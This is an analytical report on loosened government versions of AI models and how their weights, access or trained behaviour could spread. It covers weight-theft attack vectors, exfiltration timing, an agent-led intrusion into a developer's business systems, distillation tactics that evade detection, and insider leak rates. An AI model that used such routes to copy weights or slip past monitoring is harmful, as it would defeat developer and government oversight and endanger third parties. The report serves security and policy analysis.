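# How AI Models Loosened for Government Use Could Spread Beyond Their Intended Users

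## What permissive government models are and what can spread

A permissive government model is a large language model that a developer supplies to a government customer and that refuses fewer requests than the developer's public version. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline requests for help with weapons and computer break-ins, among other things. This training also leads the models to refuse some people who have a legitimate reason to ask, as soldiers and intelligence analysts often do. Since March 2025, at least one American developer, Anthropic, has supplied the Pentagon with a version of its model that refuses less, and its competitors have sold to the Pentagon on loosened terms of their own.

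The worry is that what the agencies have will spread beyond them. How serious that would be depends on what spreads and on which safeguards the developer had loosened, since several separate ones keep users from getting harmful answers.

### The layers that hold a model back

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Without the developer's help or knowledge, anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most customers never hold the file and have only access, which means they send requests to a model hosted by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back.

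A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user asks. Some refusals are trained into the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Others come from a filter, a separate program on the host's servers that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The host can switch off a filter for a single customer without changing the model, but removing a trained refusal requires changing the weights. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Trained refusals, filters and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards.

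A usage policy is the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. It places no technical limits on the model. A customer who breaks the policy risks losing the service if the developer finds out. Contract terms can also override the policy. Since late 2025, the Pentagon has asked AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", a term that lets it use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy prohibits it.

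How much the technical layers get in a soldier's way is something that FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and so has a commercial interest in finding the public ones wanting. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model might well consider unsafe. The team put these to 31 public models and three military ones. Some of the results, in per cent of questions:

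| Model | Answered | Refused | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 46.6 | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 42.1 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 38.0 | 60.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.0 |

The rest of the responses were evasive or pleaded lack of knowledge. Because the veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, the figures don't show how often a model would refuse to help draft a supply order, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Still, the figures differ very widely between developers. Filters probably caused the blank responses, which the team counted separately because a host can remove a filter far more easily than it can change what the model learned in training.

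The bottom two rows are unusual. EdgeRunner 20B is the company's own military model, made by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). Training on military material barely changed its refusals, which shows that a model can be military without being permissive.

The best public account of the layers in an actual government product is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It sets out the undisputed facts in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the government in March 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the second layer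 is only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon's work in January 2026 was also looser than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge called those two prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

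The same order describes a small case in which Anthropic apparently accommodated a customer without providing a special model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The order does not specify the prompts or which layer Anthropic adjusted.

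### The products

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of models for US national security customers only, with access limited to people working in classified environments. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, published by Nextgov/FCW, cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top secret settings. Anthropic's only statement about refusals was that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also promoted their ability to work with languages, intelligence and defence documents, and cybersecurity data, and said they had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

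Nine months later, Anthropic's lawyers described the product more broadly. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, says Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests that would be off limits to civilians, such as those involving classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. The product was also intended for more users by then. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded an August 2025 agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. The complaint refers only to "Anthropic services" when describing this agreement, so some offices may have been due to receive something closer to the commercial product. The government cancelled the arrangement in the 2026 dispute.

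The other three products are on GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that two more were added on August 31, 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's xAI. Claude is missing because of the contract dispute. The Pentagon intends the portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) counted almost 1.7 million users by July. The models are used there only for unclassified work and are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

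The official descriptions of these products list routine uses and features. ChatGPT Mil is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Grok for Government has several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks". The Pentagon's launch announcements did not mention refusals, and the little that has come out about them came through the press and rivals.

In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) of the news site Semafor cited people briefed on the matter as saying that Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and had also removed some restrictions from the models themselves. He did not specify which restrictions. OpenAI had accepted the clause too, but was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails, so it might still refuse some prompts. OpenAI's own announcement that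 week, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), described "a custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI customised only the hosting and features, which is plausible, but nobody outside has been able to check.

Classified networks are covered by separate contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI took a classified contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company promised not to supply "guardrails off" models, to keep full discretion over its safeguards and to deploy only through the cloud. It added that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails and relied primarily on usage policies". OpenAI was describing its competitors a day after winning a deal that one of them had lost, but its claim agrees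 fairly well with what the court later found about Claude Gov.

In April, Google made a classified agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose" and, according to Reuters' account in The Jerusalem Post, obliges the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's "full discretion" and quoted Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, who objected that Google "can't veto usage". Because such a clause doesn't fix how permissive the model will be, the Pentagon's model may refuse much less by the end of the contract than it did at the start, without a new agreement.

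### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

Two of the Pentagon contract documents now public contain a request that OpenAI minimize its model's refusals, though the Pentagon and OpenAI both disown them as drafts. The Intercept revealed them in September 2026 in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, after suing for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act.

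The article centres on one of them, P00003, an expanded version of the prototype contract that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI was to provide, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defines Mission Models as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". There is no indication of what the problem sets contain or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

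Whether it agreed to this wording is unclear. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, not drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, admitted to being unsure what it was, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

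OpenAI issued a firmer denial. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the wording in an earlier draft and removed it after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said no "active" contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. Neither side released the signed text.

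OpenAI signed the next version, for classified networks, on February 27. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, a companion article on the full release of more than 400 pages, reports that two of the documents call for fewer refusals and that the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 text is also blacked out. The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's matching contracts for classified networks.

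OpenAI may well be right that it struck the phrase out. Agencies do release the wrong file, and OpenAI would be foolish to issue a false denial about a signed contract during a lawsuit over it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI, over copyright.) But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted such a model enough to write it into a draft, and the later contract still included something called Mission Models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, took "minimal refusal" to mean "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but the phrase could also describe a model that seldom refuses the sort of questions EdgeRunner's veterans wrote and still refuses many others. The text that would show which reading is right is redacted.

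### Secret documents, weapons and cyberattack

Very little is public about what these models will do that the ordinary ones will not. The four companies have not published refusal rates for their government versions, lists of the kinds of request they now allow, or side-by-side comparisons. The only public information is a few phrases in announcements and court filings, which describe two largely unrelated abilities.

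One change is that the model handles secret material without refusing. A public model may decline to summarise a page stamped SECRET, as if the page had leaked. That is sensible for the public, but a model that does this is useless to an analyst whose every page is stamped. In June 2025, Anthropic advertised that it had removed this refusal. The change would be of almost no use to an outsider, since it helps only people who already have secret documents.

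A criminal or a hostile state could directly use a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks. There is less evidence that developers have loosened their models in these areas, and it mostly concerns what their policies allow. Anthropic's public policy prohibits exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and designing weapons, while the Pentagon's version permits offensive cyber operations. In its complaint, Anthropic also listed software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber work among Claude's defence applications. But permission to attack computers doesn't help a customer get an attack from the model if its training still makes it refuse to write one. How far Anthropic changed the training on this point is not public. Nothing in the announcements, the court record or the readable parts of the contracts indicates that any developer has relaxed its models' refusals on biological, chemical or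 nuclear weapons.

Many questions about explosives, terrorist methods and targeting fall between the two. Soldiers have reason to ask them, but other people might ask them for worse reasons. Most of the argument about refusals in military models is about these questions, and they are also where a leaked model would be hardest to judge from outside.

### Four things that can spread

"The model got out" could describe four different events, and what would prevent one of them may do nothing about another.

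Weights spread when someone copies the file. If a technician at a defence contractor took Claude Gov home on a drive, the copy would keep whatever permissiveness Anthropic trained into it, but the risk-scoring monitor would stay on the contractor's system. Anthropic could do nothing about the copy afterwards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down even the legitimate copies once they are in place, because its role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. OpenAI's promise to deploy only through the cloud reduces this risk because there are fewer places to copy the file from.

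Access spreads when more people can send requests to a model that stays where it is. For example, an employee with a GenAI.mil account spreads access by typing in questions for a friend outside the organization. Any filters still apply, the host can log the requests, and an administrator can end the access by closing the account.

Contract terms can spread without any model spreading. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon was asking particular companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a clause of this kind go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Suppliers who had never discussed the matter now faced the same demand, though their software had not changed. Such a clause makes a model more permissive only if the developer loosens the safeguards to match, as Google and xAI reportedly did. OpenAI reportedly did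 not do so on GenAI.mil.

Trained behaviour spreads from one model to another through training. A developer might write thousands of examples to teach a government model to answer questions about munitions, then leave some of them in the training material for its next commercial model, which would become more likely to answer them too. This could happen without theft, a shared password or a new contract, and possibly without anyone at the company noticing. Refusals can be inherited in a similar way. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse some requests, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that nearly all of those refusals remained after EdgeRunner retrained the model for soldiers. A tendency to comply could carry over in the same way.

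## Theft of model weights by outsiders

Theft of model weights is the hardest kind of leak to undo, because the developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or shut it off. To steal and use a model, a thief must find a copy, gain access to it, move a very large file out unnoticed and then run it.

### From finding a copy to running it

A thief needs to steal only the least protected copy of a model's weights, and there is usually more than one. A developer keeps copies on the machines that trained the model, on research systems and on the servers that handle customer requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also considers deployments "where a separate organization runs the model independently", which is roughly the position of Claude Gov once Anthropic has handed it over.

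Someone who wants a permissive model may not need the government's copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on developers' defences, notes that AI companies commonly keep "helpful-only" models for safety tests and research. It describes these as versions without safeguards in the model itself, so they may well refuse less than any model the Pentagon has.

There are many ways to reach a copy. After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, among others, RAND listed 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories:

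| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw unknown to the vendor |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure extra copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Reaching closed data or networks | 3 | Getting into a network with no outside connection |
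| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier that holds useful information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods against real targets. A thief would probably combine several, for instance by using a stolen password to enter the office network and then a software flaw to reach the servers that hold the weights. Strong protection against one category of attack does little to stop the others.

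Moving the file out takes time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or about one terabyte. At one megabyte per second, the transfer time is:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

Copying a one-terabyte file of model weights over a network takes about 12 days at one megabyte per second, and the transfer must go unquestioned throughout. At 100 megabytes per second it takes less than three hours, while at 10 kilobytes per second it takes more than three years. The thief could first shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one would cut the 12 days to six, with some loss of quality. A thief with physical access to the machine might not need the network, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

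The host can therefore make theft much harder by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate use. Its effectiveness depends largely on how many people the model serves. If each user receives ten five-kilobyte answers a day, the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by July 2026 would draw about one megabyte per second, and a cap of twice that rate would still allow the 12-day theft. At the same usage, a classified system with 5,000 users would send out only 250 megabytes a day, and with a cap of twice that amount the theft would take about 11 years.

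The last step, running the model, is the easiest for a well-funded thief. If the developer has encrypted the file, the thief also needs the keys. A one-terabyte model needs about a terabyte of memory on AI chips, which means one or two specialised servers that the thief could buy for several hundred thousand dollars or rent. The thief must also know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND thought this was easier to steal than the weights and might be inferred from them. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing needed to run a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

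### Security levels and where developers stand

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
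| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

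SL4 is meant to defend against attackers who can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 is meant to protect the few targets that a leading state wants most. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight.

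The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, in May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) set out a detailed standard for that level, but only in its first revision.

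*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most recent published assessment of developers' security, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. If that is right, they can probably stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has gone further in some respects. It lets only approved programs run and limits outgoing bandwidth, though it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

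An earlier essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gave lower security ratings. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, claimed SL2 for itself, and the essay's guess for OpenAI was slightly above that. The companies may have improved since. The difference could also come from guesswork, because neither assessment is an audit and OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about its security.

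RAND's experts estimated what each class of attacker could do in 2024 and warned that their estimates might change. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A gang with a strong AI model may now be able to carry out attacks that only a state could have managed in 2024. If so, an SL3 system built to the 2024 list would stop fewer attackers than SL3 is meant to stop.

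### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed on October 26, 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staffers of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents went in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

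According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had failed (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

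The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral presented it as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He considered the problem significant and common to many companies, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

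The episode is a poor test of the defences around the weights because the agents' successful route ended in the business systems. Anthropic's account of the failed direct attempts is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic is also the company with the most to lose.

The internal messages are more worrying than the salaries. They could help a thief with the first step, finding out where a model is and who looks after it. In a similar case in April 2026, a small group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, though not to its weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had a contractor's access and guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Messages can also contain secrets that are valuable on their own and easier to leak than a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point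 out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods behind a model.

### Whether government hosting helps

A classified network has advantages in protecting model weights. RAND judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 requires an isolated network and protection equivalent to that of top secret material. A government facility that already handles such material can provide both, but a developer can hardly isolate a product that customers reach over the internet. A classified network also has few users, so its host can tightly cap outgoing data. GenAI.mil has less of either advantage because it is unclassified and has far more users.

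Isolating the government's copy of a permissive model does not protect the developer's copy. The developer trained the model and presumably keeps it, so the government's copy gives thieves a second target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign service has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the developer's copy and an independent 1 per cent chance of stealing the classified one. The chance that it gets at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or just under 6 per cent. The second copy therefore adds about one percentage point of risk, and would add much more if it were badly guarded. Government hosting would lower the total risk only if the developer deleted its own copy or moved it behind equally strong defences, and a developer that still has to update the model has good reason to keep a copy it can easily access.

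Each new site also needs people to install, update and back up the model. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have authorised access to the weights. That limit is harder to keep when a developer, a contractor and an agency each have their own administrators. An outsider can steal credentials even from a loyal administrator.

Classified systems can also be breached. RAND cites serious breaches at several US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme. More recently, an unnamed US official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* described a test in which Anthropic and intelligence agencies used Mythos to find weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. The official's account does not establish that an enemy could have used those weaknesses to copy a large file,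 and agencies run such tests to fix the weaknesses they find. But other states will soon have models like Mythos, if they don't already.

Foreign states would have more reason to steal a government model than a commercial one of similar ability. With the weights, an adversary could search privately for inputs that make the model give wrong answers, then use those inputs against the forces that rely on it. This would be worth doing even if the model refused as many requests as the public version. It could also make the model one of the few targets for which a leading state reserves its best operations.

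Deployment in the field would be riskier still. An enemy who captures a laptop, vehicle or drone carrying a model can take as long as necessary to defeat the hardware's protections. Models for such devices are also smaller, so they are quicker to copy over a network. A model with 20 billion parameters, the size of EdgeRunner 20B, takes up 20 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and could be copied in under six hours at one megabyte per second.

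OpenAI's cloud-only condition for its classified work rules out this kind of loss. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* traces the condition to a staff memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to keep its models in the cloud and off "edge" systems such as autonomous weapons. Altman appears to have been concerned about how the military would use the models, not about theft. The condition helps with both, but the weights are still on the cloud servers that run the model for the Pentagon.

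### The Shadow Brokers

The best-known case of stolen government capabilities doing damage elsewhere began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Its April 2017 release included EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw to take over computers across a network without their users doing anything. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

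In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the US government later attributed to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread between computers. According to RAND, it affected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June, NotPetya, a destructive program that the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, used EternalBlue along with other methods. Its estimated cost exceeded $10 billion. Much of the harm from the two attacks fell on hospitals, shipping companies and others that had no part in any conflict between intelligence agencies.

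Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, so the case doesn't show whether outsiders or insiders are the greater danger. But it makes it hard to argue that a model is safe simply because a secretive agency holds it. The NSA had strong reasons to protect the tools and still lost them, and other governments were using them within months.

The comparison with AI models is imperfect. EternalBlue was a small program that could run on ordinary computers and do one harmful thing very reliably, while a stolen model needs expensive servers and its user must still turn its answers into an attack. But Microsoft could protect people from EternalBlue with an update, and a model's developer can't send an update to a stolen copy. The thief can keep using it indefinitely, and it loses value only as better models become available.

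### Distillation

An outsider who can't get a model's weights can try to imitate the model instead. In distillation, a company sends the model a large number of prompts, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company needs only access to the model, and this spreads the model's trained behaviour without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

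The companies allegedly spread their requests over many channels so that no single American firm would see the whole pattern. Some requests went directly to the developers and some through cloud providers or resellers that disguise who is asking. Others went through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around the developers' bans on users in China. Teams of programmers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

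NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, which may overstate its role. Developers first train large models on trillions of tokens, and a few billion tokens from distillation could not replace that stage. They could greatly help later training in particular skills such as programming, and most of the skills listed in the advisory are of this kind.

The models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied are commercial or open-weight. This limits what the two companies could have learned about forbidden subjects, because when a public model refuses a question, the copier gets only the refusal. A permissive government model would answer those questions.

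A model on a classified network would be much harder to query, however. Every channel in the advisory depends on commercially sold access, and nobody resells accounts on a classified network. Its users are known and vetted, the host can log what they ask, and someone would have to carry the answers out of the network. One person who asked 100 questions a day and received 1,000 tokens each time would need about 27 years to collect a billion tokens. On GenAI.mil, a foreign intelligence service with 1,000 hijacked accounts could collect that many in ten days at the same rate, but only if the administrators ignored the signs that NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for, such as accounts that run at full capacity from the moment they open.

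These figures are for copying a broad range of skills. Someone who only wanted to teach another model to comply with certain requests might need a few thousand answers, which they could collect through one account in a couple of months without attracting much attention. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model would usually be easier.

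## Leaks by people with security clearances

The people who run a model already work behind the defences that outsiders have to get past. An administrator who installs and backs up a permissive government model may be able to copy its weights during routine work. An analyst who only types in questions can't do that, but could lend a friend their account or carry answers out of the building. The main risk from insiders is therefore that they leak the weights, and a lesser risk is that they give others access to the model.

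The government screens people mainly through security clearances, which permit someone to see classified information after a background investigation. Millions of Americans hold one, and very few of them are publicly known to have leaked. That is reassuring only to the extent that the few people who look after a model resemble clearance holders as a whole.

### How many hold clearances and how many leak

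The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, distinguishes between people who are eligible to see secrets and people who currently have access to them. According to its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4,243,937 people were eligible on October 1, 2019, but only 2,949,756 had access. Of those with access, 1,251,958 were cleared for Top Secret material.

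The number of people with security clearances varies considerably. It was about 4.9 million in October 2012, according to FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. It fell from 5.1 million to just over 4 million in the three years to 2016, according to Aftergood's *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (2018). By early fiscal 2026, about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information and 2.2 to 2.4 million had it, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Those figures draw on Pentagon data, which may not cover quite the same population as the earlier counts. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, also found that more than 60 per cent of the agencies' clearance data it reviewed for fiscal 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

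For the number of leakers, the best public source is a database of Americans who spied against their country. PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security, has kept it since 1987. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, counted 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Herbig (2017), in *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015*, counted 209. The database therefore grew by 36 people in about eight years. If there were 4.5 million clearance holders on average during that time, the rate was:

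36 ÷ (8 × 4,500,000) = 1 per million person-years

One person-year is one person holding a clearance for one year. The rate is rough, and it is inflated because some of the 36 had probably started spying before 2007 and came to light later, and because the database includes some people who had no clearance when they spied. Secrecy also lowers the rate by hiding some cases. According to an earlier PERSEREC study quoted by History News Network, government records contain more cases than the study's 150, but the rest are classified.

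For comparison, the Cato Institute (2021) estimated that, in a given year, about one in 2.2 million immigrants to the United States spied or committed a related crime and was found out. That is nearly half the rate for clearance holders, although the great majority of immigrants have no secrets to pass on. Counting only immigrants who have secrets would give a much higher rate. The same problem affects the rate for clearance holders, most of whom have never been able to copy anything as valuable as a model.

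### From a rate to a probability

To get from a leak rate to the chance that a particular model leaks, one can use the formula

P = 1 − exp(−rNT)

where P is the chance of at least one leak, r is the number of leaks per person-year, N is the number of people able to copy the weights and T is the number of years. The product rNT is the expected number of leaks. If leaks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is exp(−rNT), and P is what remains. For small values P is almost equal to rNT, so twice as many administrators means about twice the risk.

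Suppose 500 people can copy a model's weights for five years, giving 2,500 person-years of access. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 4 million clearance holders were responsible for ten relevant leaks in 15 years. The leak rate, r, is then 10 ÷ (15 × 4,000,000), or 0.17 per million person-years, and the probability of a leak, P, is about 0.04 per cent. If all ten leakers belonged to a group of 50,000 people who could copy data in bulk, r rises to 13 per million and P to about 3 per cent. Both estimates are about 80 times as large because the same ten leaks are divided among fewer people.

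Real inputs give an even wider spread:

| Comparison group | Leaks counted | Leaks per million person-years | P for 500 people over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clearance holders, 2007–2015 | 36 | 1 | 0.25% |
| People with Top Secret access, 2010–2025 | 5 very large or damaging leaks | 0.25 | 0.06% |
| NSA system administrators, 2004–2013 | 1 (Edward Snowden) | 100 | 22% |

The top row uses Herbig's two counts. The middle row counts only the leaks by Chelsea Manning, Snowden, Harold Martin, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira and assumes that the Top Secret population stayed at its 2019 size. The number of administrators in the bottom row comes from Keith Alexander, who said in 2013, when he was director of the NSA, that the agency had about 1,000.

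The 22 per cent is almost certainly too high. It is based on one man, and the table includes the NSA's administrators only because he was one of them. The rate would have been much lower if the group had included administrators at every other agency. The 0.25 per cent is probably too low, because most clearance holders are more like a cleared truck driver than an administrator with wide permissions, and the administrator is a far better match for someone who looks after model weights.

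The number of people with access (N) affects the risk as much as the leak rate per person (r), and is easier to control. Neither the Pentagon nor the developers have said how many people can copy the weights of a government model. If it were 30, in line with the few dozen that some of RAND's experts recommended, even the NSA administrators' rate would give only a 1.5 per cent chance of a leak over five years. Better background checks are unlikely to reduce the risk that much.

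The 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by July 2026 can only send prompts, so they don't count toward N. At one leak per million person-years, a group this size would produce eight or nine leakers in five years. They could leak prompts and answers or share their accounts, but they could not leak the model.

### Five large leaks

The five leakers in the table's middle row had little in common besides a Top Secret clearance:

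| Person | Access | Motive | Volume taken | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | To expose the conduct of the wars | About 750,000 documents | About 4 months (2010) |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor and system administrator | To expose mass surveillance | Up to 1.5 million documents, by a disputed official count | About 11 months (2013) |
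| Harold Martin | Contractor at the NSA and other agencies | Compulsive hoarding, according to his lawyers | About 50 terabytes | About 20 years (2016) |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA programmer who built hacking tools | Revenge on colleagues, according to prosecutors | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | About 11 months (2017) |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | To impress friends online | Hundreds of documents | About 15 months (2023) |

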